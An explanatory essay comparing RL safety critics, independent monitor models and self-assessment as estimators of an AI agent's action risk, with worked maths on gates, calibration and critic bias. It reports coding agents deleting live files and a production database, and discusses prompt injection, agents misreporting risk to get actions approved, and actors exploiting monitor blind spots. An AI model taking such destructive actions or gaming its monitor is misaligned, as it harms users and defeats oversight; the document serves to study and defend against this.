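# Who should estimate the risk of an AI agent's action: a separate safety critic or the acting model itself

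## What a risk estimate is for, and who can supply it

An AI agent is a trained model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands on a computer, sending email, moving money or steering a robot. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so a person or a program has to judge beforehand how likely they are to cause harm. In coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the user at first made that judgment by approving each command. Developers now leave much of it to software, either the agent's own model or a separate system. Which one should estimate the risk depends on the errors each one makes.

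An agent may delete files because it wrongly believes nobody uses them. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes one such case. A developer had told a coding agent to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the live files. The agent's cleanup followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history from which the developer could have restored them. In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted a storage volume, guessing that this would affect only the test environment. The deletion wiped the production database, Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

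Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches. An attacker may have planted instructions in something the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. Both deletions look like honest mistakes, with some overeagerness at PocketOS, where nobody had asked for a deletion.

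### The gate and its threshold

A risk estimate is a stated probability that a proposed action will lead to a specified harm. The harm must be specified because the chance that an agent deletes a file somebody needs differs from the chance that its bug fix fails, and a failed fix may hurt nobody. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) requires only that harm be an event that either happens or does not, which allows many definitions. A gate is the rule for deciding, based on the estimate, whether to run the action, block it or escalate it to a person.

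The simplest gate follows from expected value. Suppose an action has benefit B and probability p of causing harm of size H. Running the action yields B − p × H on average, and blocking it yields 0. So the agent should act only when p × H is less than B, or p is below B/H. If clearing out the folder has a benefit of 1 and losing live files is a harm of 1,000, the threshold is 0.001.

Now suppose the true risk is 0.005 but the reported risk is 0.0005. The expected loss based on the report is 0.5, which is less than the benefit, so the gate allows the action. The true expected loss is 5, which leaves the user with a net expected loss of 4. A tenfold error in the other direction does much less harm. If the true risk is 0.0005 but the reported risk is 0.005, the gate blocks the action and the user forgoes an expected net gain of 0.5. When H is large relative to B, understating the risk does more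 harm than overstating it.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same kind of rule for an agent choosing between acting and asking a human. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 75%. They also prove that a constant bias in the estimate raises expected loss, because it shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias. When the threshold is 0.001, even an error of one percentage point is ten times the threshold. Estimates this small are also slow to check, because it takes about 3,000 independent runs without a single harm to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.001.

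The severity of the harm matters as much as its probability. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares a read-only search with an irreversible transfer, each with a 20% chance of error. A gate based only on probability would treat them alike. The paper's controller instead multiplies the probability by an estimate of how severe the consequence would be. In a worked example, three calls have the same probability of failure, but the controller runs one directly, sends another to a sandbox (an isolated environment) and refers the third to a human.

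Estimates of H tend to be rough. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and something like leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. Good backups lower H. If they cut H from 1,000 to 10, the threshold in the example rises to 0.1. PocketOS kept its recent backups on the same volume as the data, so they barely lowered H.

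Many gates have an option between running an action and blocking it. *DreamGuard* (2026) can hold an action when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over several steps. *NEXUS* (2026) has one threshold for asking the user and a higher one for blocking. The values that did best on its validation data were 0.10 and 0.30, both at least a hundred times the threshold for the folder. These values were chosen for their performance on a synthetic benchmark, so someone protecting a particular database would have to work out their own.

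### Calibration and discrimination

A gate's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it passes as safe, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags as risky. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. How good this trade-off is depends on the quality of the risk estimates.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the actions an estimator rates at a 1% risk of harm, about one in a hundred should turn out harmful. Discrimination is the ability to rate harmful actions as riskier than harmless ones.

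- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts estimates into bins by their stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average estimate and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin: ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |frequency_b − estimate_b|. Zero is perfect.
- The Brier score is the average of (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better.
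- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Applied to risk: draw one harmful and one harmless action at random and bet that the harmful one has the higher estimate. AUROC is how often you would win, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

An estimator can have either property without the other. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 100 would destroy something people need. Estimator A gives every deletion a risk of 0.1. Estimator B gives each harmful deletion 0.0008 and each harmless one 0.0002.

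| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gate at 0.001 | blocks all 1,000 | runs all 1,000 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish harmful deletions from harmless ones, so no cut-off can separate them. B ranks every harmful deletion above every harmless one, but its estimates for the harmful ones are too low by a factor of more than a thousand, so all 100 go through. Given a record of past outcomes, an engineer could fix this by moving the cut-off to 0.0005, and the gate would then stop all the harmful deletions and no others.

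The Brier scores barely differ. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score combines calibration, resolution (how far the estimates separate the cases) and uncertainty, which depends only on how common the outcome is. If a paper reports only a Brier score, readers therefore can't tell how well calibrated the estimates are or how far they separate the cases.

Real estimators show the same split between calibration and ranking. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model which inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex estimate whether code fixes written by the same model would work. Rescaling the estimates against known outcomes cut their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but their AUROC was 0.58, and this kind of rescaling doesn't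 improve the ranking. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, recalibration cut ECE by 94.5% but the Brier score by only 9.3%.

Calibration is often easier to fix than discrimination when there are plenty of outcomes to learn from, but rare catastrophes provide few. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates the effect of weak discrimination on factual questions, where AUROC values mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. At an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the simulated error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of the correct answers. A gate that ranked actions as poorly would presumably have to block a lot of harmless work.

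Averages can also mislead. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's escalation behaviour that it estimated its own accuracy at 80% overall, close to the true 78%. But its estimates for individual groups of cases ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high, and these errors largely cancelled in the average.

### Three sources

A safety critic is a function, learned from observed failures, that predicts how likely failure is after a given action in a given state. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a critic alongside a control policy in simulated tasks where failure was tolerable, such as a four-legged robot that could fall over. Each state was labeled only as safe or unsafe, and the critic used a recursion over successive states to turn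 those labels into a probability of failing later. The method then ruled out every action whose estimated probability exceeded a threshold, and the policy chose among the rest.

An independent monitor is a separately run model that judges a proposed action before it executes. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, a classifier allows or blocks each command that simpler rules have not already cleared. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar monitor for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A second agent approves or denies actions that would leave the sandbox, taking into account what the user wanted and what the action is likely to do. Both monitors return a decision, whereas a safety critic returns a number. The threshold is therefore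 implicit in the monitor's judgment, and an operator cannot simply set it to B/H.

The third source is self-assessment, an estimate by the acting model, which proposes and carries out the action. This takes little extra computation, since the model is already running and has the context. Kaddour and colleagues ask for the "probability that I succeed" before, during and after the attempt. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju observe that every tool call is a choice to go ahead instead of asking for guidance, so an agent gives an estimate of a sort even when nobody asks for one. After the PocketOS deletion, the founder asked the agent to explain itself, and it replied that it had not checked whether the volume was shared across environments. The right question beforehand might have drawn out a useful warning, but an explanation written after the deletion is poor evidence that it would have.

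### Degrees of separation

Three concerns motivate using an outside estimator. The first is shared errors. An agent that has mistaken a pointer for a folder may repeat the mistake when it estimates the risk of deleting it, though an outside model could make the same mistake. The second is incentives, since training that rewards a model for finishing tasks may favour risk estimates that let it proceed. The third is deliberate misreporting, since a model with its own goal might give a false estimate to get its action approved. An estimator can be separate in several ways, which affect these concerns differently.

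The smallest step toward a separate critic is a fresh context, in which the same model judges the action in a new conversation. This could remove errors that come from the old conversation, such as an early assumption that a folder holds only copies. It could also remove any leniency toward work the model has just produced. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tests for such leniency by presenting the same action either as the model's own earlier turn or as new material from the user, then comparing the ratings. A fresh context would not fill gaps in the model's knowledge or remove a hidden goal if it had one.

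A model with different weights, such as an older or smaller one from the same developer, is a more independent estimator. A goal that arose in training one model may not exist in the other, so this separation could help guard against deliberate misreporting. When Anthropic described auto mode, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 regardless of which Claude model was acting. Two models from one company may still share much of their training data.

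The main argument for using an estimator from a different model family is that it may share fewer of the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. An estimator from another developer might also be less likely to have a hidden goal compatible with the agent's.

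A different training objective speaks to incentives. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent optimized to complete the task comes under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle, while their reviewer has the narrower job of deciding whether the action should run. But a narrower job is an instruction, and their reviewer is GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model. A safety critic differs more deeply, since its training penalizes wrong predictions of failure and pays nothing for finished tasks. (It is less separate in another respect: the critic of Srinivasan and colleagues learned from the acting policy's own experience, so neither knows much about situations the policy never reached.)

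Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take this idea furthest. They propose a predictor whose training never uses the consequences of its predictions as a reward, so it isn't rewarded for giving a low estimate that lets an action through. The design is also meant to guard against deliberate misreporting. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and that training doesn't directly push it toward such a pattern. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had already suggested using such a predictor as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

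Finally, the estimator can have different information from the agent. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent's arguments cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. That could reduce the effect of a misleading report, whether it comes from reward pressure or from a hidden goal. Anthropic also strips out the results of the agent's tools, which keeps instructions planted there from reaching the classifier, so that one attack does not mislead both models. Without those results, however, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up. Removing information would not have helped the developer with the 614 junctions, because the problem was a fact about the disk that a delete command need not reveal. To catch that kind of mistake, an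 estimator needs to see more than the agent took into account. Anthropic has since added some of this information by giving the classifier the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

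## Safety critics learned by reinforcement learning

A safety critic learns from failures which actions are dangerous, so nobody has to write them down. This suits robots well, because an engineer can easily tell that a robot has fallen but can't list every combination of speed and joint angle that leads to a fall. Most of the evidence on safety critics therefore comes from robots, nearly all of them simulated.

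### The recursion

A classifier that recognizes fallen robots comes too late to prevent the fall. A critic has to connect the fall to the stride that caused it, perhaps many steps earlier. Srinivasan and colleagues, who call their method SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), do this with a recursion:

Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

- Q(s,a) is the estimated risk of taking action a in state s.
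- c is 1 if s is already a failure and 0 if it isn't.
- s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that the policy (the rule that chooses the system's actions) takes there.
- E is the average over everything that might happen next.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to failures further in the future.

In a failed state, c is 1, so the second term is zero and the risk is 1. In any other state, an action's risk is the average risk of what follows, reduced slightly by γ.

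Take a robot crossing a room, with three states: steady, stumbling and fallen. From the steady state, running makes it stumble 40% of the time and walking 10% of the time. Otherwise it reaches the far wall and the episode ends safely. A stumbling robot falls half the time and otherwise also reaches the wall. With γ = 0.9, the recursion gives:

- Fallen: Q = 1
- Stumbling: Q = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45
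- Steady, running: Q = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.162
- Steady, walking: Q = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.0405

A gate with a threshold of 0.1 would block running and allow walking, even though no step from the steady state leads directly to a fall.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities of stumbling and falling, so the critic has to learn from recorded steps. Suppose all its estimates start at zero. On the first pass through the record, only the estimate for the fallen state rises, to 1. On the second pass, the estimate for stumbling rises because some recorded stumbles end in falls. On the third, the estimates for running and walking rise too. The critic is usually a neural network, and training shrinks the squared difference between Q(s,a) and the right-hand side of the recursion. The right-hand side contains the network's own estimate for the next state, so an error in that estimate spreads to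 the states that lead there.

The discount factor, γ, affects calibration. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, point out that Q is the probability of ever failing if γ is 1 and episodes end at the first failure. With a lower γ, the critic understates that probability. Running in the example leads to a fall 20% of the time, but the critic's estimate is 0.162. The gap is larger for failures further in the future. SQRL's default settings are a γ of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, so a failure certain to happen seven steps later gets a score of 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, and the gate lets the action through. The gate checks again at every step, and the estimate rises as the failure gets closer, but by then there may be no safe action left.

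When Thananjeyan and colleagues mapped their critic's estimates in navigation tasks, a very high γ spread the estimated risk so widely that safe and dangerous states became hard to distinguish. A discounted critic can still rank actions well, but an operator can't compare its output with B/H, because that output is not a calibrated probability.

### Blocking, recovering and overestimating

A system that blocks a moving robot's actions needs a fallback, since the robot can't always just stop. If none of the policy's candidate actions passes SQRL's threshold, SQRL runs the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, this action typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could get in the rest of the episode. During training, the policy is also penalized for proposing actions with high estimated risk.

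Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic and policy on an easy version of each task, then moved both to a harder version and recorded failures while the policy learned. In a navigation task where the shortest route crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell 1% of the time. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to move at 0.3 meters per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to reach 0.4, and about three times as often without a critic. When a simulated hand had to rotate a cube, their method, SQRL, dropped it less often than any other method in the comparison, but a policy without a critic became better at the rotation.

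The navigation agent was more cautious when the threshold was lower. At 0.05 it took the long way around the lava, and at 0.2 it went between the pits. The paper proves that the probability of failure stays below the threshold if three main conditions hold: the critic is exact, its training data cover every state and action that the policy later meets, and a safe action always exists. The experiments were run without assuming these conditions, so the evidence for SQRL is the measured failure rates.

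Recovery RL trains two policies: a task policy that pursues the reward and ignores safety, and a recovery policy that learns only to lower the critic's risk estimate. When the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy still has to learn what its proposals lead to, so the training data pair each outcome with the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy's action was carried out. Without this relabeling, the agent rarely completed its task.

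Before the agent began to learn, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the critic on failures they had staged, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. They then measured the ratio of successes to violations, such as hitting a wall or toppling a block. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it was 3 times as high.

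They also checked whether the recovery policy was already active when a violation happened. If it was, the critic had detected the danger but the recovery failed or started too late. If it wasn't, the critic had missed the danger. The two percentages are for a recovery policy that reacts directly and one that plans with a learned model of how the world responds.

| Task | Violations among the staged steps | Later violations with recovery already active |
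|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,163 of 10,000 | 83% / 86% |
| Maze, from camera images | 3,466 of 20,000 | 72% / 58% |
| Extracting a block | 363 of 20,000 | 95% / 98% |
| Extracting a block near a moving arm | 896 of 20,000 | 55% / 27% |
| Surgical robot, from camera images | 649 of 6,000 | 0% / not run |

These percentages leave out the violations that recovery prevented, so they don't give the critic's miss rate. The critic warned before nearly all the violations in the plain block task, but before far fewer when a second arm was moving through the workspace. On the real robot, it warned before none of the violations that occurred.

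Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make the critic overestimate danger on purpose. They add a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's current actions)

Minimizing this term raises the risk estimates for actions the policy would choose now and lowers them for actions already in the record. An action the policy has only recently started to favor therefore looks risky until the record contains evidence about it. The constant α sets how strongly the term shifts the estimates.

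The gate samples up to 100 actions and runs the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the threshold. The threshold is (1 − γ) × (allowed failure rate − recent failure rate), so it tightens as recent failures increase. With γ at 0.99, an allowed rate of 3% and a recent rate of 1%, it is 0.0002. If the recent rate exceeds the allowed rate, the threshold is negative and no action can pass, so the gate runs the least risky candidate.

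Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. A point and a car had to navigate around traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or without leaving a marked area, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Some failures still occurred even with the allowed rate set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The average failure rate dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes.

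The paper also derives an upper bound on the probability of failure, but the bound gives little assurance at the settings used in the experiments. It guarantees the allowed failure rate in the worst case only if the critic's overestimate is larger than 2√(2δ)γ/(1 − γ), where δ limits how far the policy can change in one update. With the paper's values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that threshold is about 28, while the critic's estimates can't go above 1.

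### Why a separate critic depends on its actor

Although a safety critic has its own network and training objective, it depends on the actor (the policy whose actions it judges) in three ways.

The recursion contains the actor's next action, a′. Suppose the robot in the example learns to catch itself when it stumbles, so that only 10% of stumbles end in a fall instead of 50%. The chance that running leads to a fall drops from 20% to 4%, although the floor and the stride are the same. If an engineer then attached this critic to a robot that still falls in 50% of its stumbles, the critic would understate the risk of running by a factor of five.

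The actor also produces most of the critic's data. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that a critic trained on the whole training history would overestimate risk, because early policies often failed soon after a cautious action. So they collected the critic's data from recent policies whose actions the critic had already filtered. This made the estimates more relevant to the current actor, but the critic's filtering also affected the data it learned from.

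The third dependence comes from selection, and collecting more typical data doesn't remove it. An actor that prefers actions with low risk estimates will tend to pick the ones whose risk the critic has underestimated. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, identify this as a major cause of safety violations during training. If each estimate is the true risk Q plus noise ε that averages zero, then

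E[min(Q + ε)] ≤ min Q

In words, the lowest of several noisy estimates is on average no higher than the lowest true risk, and usually it is lower.

Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a true risk of 0.10. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Each estimate is right on average, so a test that checked one action at a time would find no bias. But the lowest of ten such estimates is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

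0.10 − 1.54 × 0.03 ≈ 0.054

The selected action's estimated risk is about half its true risk. A gate with a threshold of 0.08 should block all ten actions. Any single estimate has about a 25% chance of falling below 0.08, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 95%. With 100 candidates, the number Bharadhwaj and colleagues sample, the lowest estimate would average about 0.025.

The recursion can make this worse. If an earlier state has ten actions that all lead to this one, the true risk there is still 0.10, ignoring the discount. But if the critic learns from the lowest estimate at the next step, its estimates for those ten actions will center on 0.054. With fresh noise of the same size, the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.008.

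Many methods adjust the policy gradually in whatever direction lowers the estimated cost, instead of picking the minimum from a list. Gao and colleagues argue that gradual adjustment has a similar effect, since it follows the critic's errors as well as the true costs. High-reward actions that break the constraint can then look safe, and the policy learns to take them.

They measured the bias in two established algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization and PID Lagrangian. Both maximize reward while trying to keep a running total of costs, such as time spent in hazards, below a limit. At various points in training, they compared the critic's estimate with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critics in both algorithms consistently and significantly underestimated the cost across the environments tested. These critics predict total cost rather than the probability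 of failure, but the argument about selection applies to both.

The same pressure could arise when developers train a language-model agent against a monitor's verdict. Noisy estimates and an actor that searches for low ones are enough to create it, even if the actor has no hidden goal or intent to mislead.

### Correcting the bias

One remedy is to make the critic overestimate the risk of every action. In the ten-action example, adding 0.05 to every estimate would bring the lowest one back to about 0.10. But the estimate for an action scored on its own would now average 0.15, so the gate would block more harmless work. If the critic overestimates too much, the gate blocks every action and the agent could go on sampling forever, which is partly why Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the search at 100 candidates.

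Gao and colleagues instead raise the estimates near known dangers. Their method, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states from recent experience. It compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in memory and adds an extra cost that grows with the similarity. The weight on this extra cost rises when the critic has been underestimating and falls when it has been overestimating. This correction also depends on observed outcomes, because MICE needs the true cost to set the weight and approximates it from what happened in recent episodes.

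In tests on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, MICE brought the bias close to zero and reduced violations, while its rewards were generally similar to or better than those of the other methods. In the running tasks, it kept the cost within the limit throughout training. Replacing the memory with a fixed extra cost of 3, 5 or 15 hurt performance, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3. At least in this setup, making the critic more pessimistic did not reliably make the agent safer, and it mattered where the critic was pessimistic.

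Another remedy is to train several critics. Recovery RL trains two and uses the higher estimate for each action. If the two critics in the ten-action example had independent errors, the lowest of the ten higher estimates would average about 0.080, which is better than 0.054 but still below the true 0.10. If both critics made identical errors, the second would add nothing. Gao and colleagues tested a two-critic version of PID Lagrangian and found that it reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining bias to errors the two networks share.

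Larger ensembles have the same limitation. Averaging 20 critics with independent errors would reduce the noise from 0.03 to about 0.007, and the lowest of ten estimates would then average about 0.09. But critics that learn from the same failures are likely to make the same errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their conservative critic with an ensemble of 20 critics, which used disagreement among its members as a sign of uncertainty. Both eventually brought failures close to zero, but the conservative critic did so much earlier in training and needed only one network. This favors conservative training when early failures would do serious damage, though the comparison covered only a few simulated robot tasks with four random seeds each.

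### Critics for language-model agents

A robot's safety critic typically receives a short list of numbers or a camera image. A language-model agent works with web pages, messages and commands, and its actions are also text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) adapts the safety critic to this setting. Its "predictive guardrail" reads text descriptions of the situation, judges the agent's proposed action and replaces the action if it is unsafe.

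The guardrail estimates how close the agent will come to failure. Its designers first define a margin ℓ, the distance between the current situation and failure, which is negative once failure has happened. For a shopping assistant, the margin could be the user's bank balance minus the monthly cost of living. The safety value function is then

V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

Here z is the agent's representation of its situation, built from its recent observations and actions. For each possible policy, the inner part finds the worst future moment. The outer part picks the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If V is negative, no policy can avoid failure from this point.

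Suppose the user has $1,200 and needs $1,000, so the margin is $200. The agent proposes a $50-a-month subscription that can't be canceled for five months. If no other money comes in, the margin falls to $150, $100, $50, $0 and then −$50. The value of this action is −50, so the guardrail should reject it. A filter that checks only the text of the purchase would probably allow it, because a $50 subscription isn't harmful in itself.

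To score a proposed action, the guardrail takes the smaller of two numbers, the margin right after the action and the expected value of the situation that follows:

Q(z,a) = min(ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)])

If the result is above zero, the action runs. Otherwise the guardrail substitutes an action from a fallback policy, which it learned together with the value function. Pandya and colleagues argue that refusing to act isn't always safe. If an agent is driving a car toward an obstacle at high speed and the guardrail only blocks its next command, the car will hit the obstacle.

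The guardrail learns from outcomes, such as collisions in a simulator, rather than from human labels on text. SQRL's critic estimates what will happen if the current policy continues, whereas the guardrail's value function estimates whether any policy could still avoid failure. Because this estimate doesn't depend on which model proposed the action, one guardrail can protect several agents without access to their weights or training data.

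This flexibility depends on the fallback. The guardrail may approve a step toward danger because a rescue is still possible, but it must then be running when the rescue is needed, and the rescue must work. Selection can also cause errors here, because the value function takes a maximum over actions, so noise will tend to make the best available escape look better than it is. The researchers train with double deep Q-learning, which others developed to reduce this kind of bias.

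The guardrail was tested in three simulated settings, in which a language model drove a car, shopped online, or advised a human driver. It identified unsafe actions more accurately than existing guardrails that learn from labeled text or from the result of a single step. It also had a higher F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of unsafe actions caught. It did not reduce the agents' task performance. The actions it substituted balanced safety and progress better than simply refusing did.

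These results suggest that critics can work on text when failure is clearly defined. Collisions and empty bank accounts are easy for a simulator to detect. The critic's output is a margin in dollars or meters rather than a risk estimate as defined earlier, so an operator can't multiply it by the size of the harm and compare the product with the benefit.

### What open-ended agents rarely offer

Training a critic requires a failure signal, the c in the recursion. For a walking robot, a sensor can supply it immediately. When an agent deletes files, the harm depends on whether somebody needed them, and the owner might not notice for weeks. A program that marked every deletion as a failure would train the critic to block routine cleanup, but marking only the deletions that drew complaints would count every unnoticed loss as safe.

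The signal also has to reflect severity. If c is either 0 or 1, losing a scratch file counts the same as losing a production database when the designers mark both as failures. They could train a separate critic for each kind of harm or use graded costs, as constrained reinforcement learning often does, but either way they would have to decide in advance which harms to measure.

The critic also needs enough failures to learn from. Recovery RL's block task used 20,000 staged steps, 363 of which were violations. If one deletion in 1,000 destroys something important, collecting 363 real examples would take about 363,000 deletions. The method still worked with 1,000 staged steps, which would contain about 18 violations at the same rate. Collecting 18 real examples would still take about 18,000 deletions, and a company would presumably change its procedures long before losing 18 databases.

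Developers can collect failures more easily in a sandbox, where an agent can wreck a copy of a database as often as they like. But the critic learns only about failures that the sandbox can produce. If no test folder contained a Windows junction, a critic would have no experience of a cleanup that follows one into live files. The coverage condition in SQRL's proof rules out such gaps, but it is much harder to meet for an agent with a command line than for a robot with a fixed set of joints.

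Developers could also train a critic on logs of past work. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, study learning from a fixed dataset, with no new trials. They begin with pessimistic cost estimates and keep the new policy close to the old one that produced the data. They also prove that the new policy's cost is at most the old policy's cost plus an amount that grows with the difference between the two policies. For a software agent, the logs would often come from an older model. The more the new model's behavior differs from the old one's, the less developers could learn about its risks from the logs.

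Critics are therefore most promising for narrow, repeated actions whose outcomes a program can check, such as trades that must stay within a spending limit, or changes to a system when developers can make a copy and break it. For a one-off command on an unfamiliar system, a critic may have no relevant failures to learn from. A reviewer built from a language model at least has general knowledge of what such commands do.

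## Independent monitor models for language-model agents

Developers use a language model's general knowledge of risky actions to build an independent monitor in two ways. They can train a model on labeled actions to output a risk score, or give a general-purpose model written instructions and ask it for a verdict. An operator can set a threshold on the trained model's score and measure which actions it lets through. Developers can start using a prompted model without labeled failures, and Anthropic and OpenAI use one to monitor their coding agents.

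### A risk score with a harm budget

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, built a monitor for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Their "Guardian" model receives the user's goal, the current screen, the recent history and the proposed action. A pretrained model turns all of this into a long list of numbers, z. A small added layer, the risk head, then reduces z to a single score:

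s = σ(Wz + b)

W and b are learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the model on recorded steps labeled harmful or safe, adjusting the weights to push s toward 1 for harmful steps and toward 0 for safe ones.

The result isn't a calibrated probability. Harmful steps are rare in ordinary phone use, so the researchers built a training set in which about half the steps were harmful, and they gave those steps extra weight. Both choices raise the scores, so an operator can't compare them with B/H. Feng and colleagues instead choose the threshold by conformal risk control, a method that uses labeled examples to keep the average rate of harm below a budget, α, set by the user. It works as follows:

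1. Collect n labeled steps that played no part in training.
2. For a candidate threshold τ, count the harmful steps that score τ or less. These are the k harmful steps the gate would run.
3. Compute (k + 1)/(n + 1). The added 1 treats the next, unseen step as a harmful one that gets through.
4. Choose the highest τ for which the result is at most α.

With 999 labeled steps and a budget of 5%, k can be at most 49. An engineer would sort the steps by score and set the threshold as high as possible while letting through no more than 49 harmful steps.

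The method guarantees that the next step has at most probability α of being both harmful and executed, provided the steps are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If the threshold were chosen with the next step's label already known, the rate of executed harm across all n + 1 steps would be at most α. Because the next step is equally likely to be any of these, its expected harm would also be at most α. The real threshold is never higher than this hypothetical one and so lets through no more harm, because the added 1 counts the next step as harmful and executed.

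The guarantee holds even if the Guardian's scores are poor, but the threshold then falls and the gate blocks more harmless steps. Small budgets require a lot of labeled data. With a budget of 0.001, no threshold qualifies if there are fewer than 999 labeled steps, and with exactly 999 the gate must block every harmful step among them.

### What the budget permits

The budget limits harmful executed steps as a share of all proposed steps. If only 2% of an agent's proposals are harmful, a gate that allows every step stays within a 5% budget. A conformal threshold controls only the average rate of harmful executed steps, whereas the expected-value rule allows an action only if it is worth its risk.

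Feng and colleagues tested a 5% budget on 1,075 held-out steps. The method chose a threshold of 0.952. Their percentages convert to these counts:

| Threshold | Steps run | Harmful steps run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 922 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 957 | 20 |
| 0.952 (conformal) | 967 | 26 |

The harm rate of 2.4% was well within the budget, but the gate rejected only 108 steps, so it missed at least 26 of the 134 harmful steps (19%). Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.952 allowed 45 more steps, 20 of them harmful. The paper counts the extra steps as an advantage. They benefit the user only if a harmful step does less than 1.25 times as much harm as a harmless step does good.

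The guarantee covers only the threshold. In the full system, rejected steps go to a second model, the Diagnostician, which recommends aborting, asking the user or reconsidering, and some of those steps end up running. With the Diagnostician included, executed harm rose by 3.25 percentage points to 5.67%, which is over the budget. The share of steps run rose by 3.35 points, so nearly all the rejected steps that ran were apparently harmful.

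When the researchers hid the proposed action from the Guardian and recalibrated, the results barely changed, with 2.70% harm and 90.23% of steps run. The user's goal and the screen apparently provided most of the information it needed. Treating the user's original goal as fixed and all text on the screen as untrusted had a much larger effect, cutting executed harm from 5.58% to 1.30% at a threshold of 0.7.

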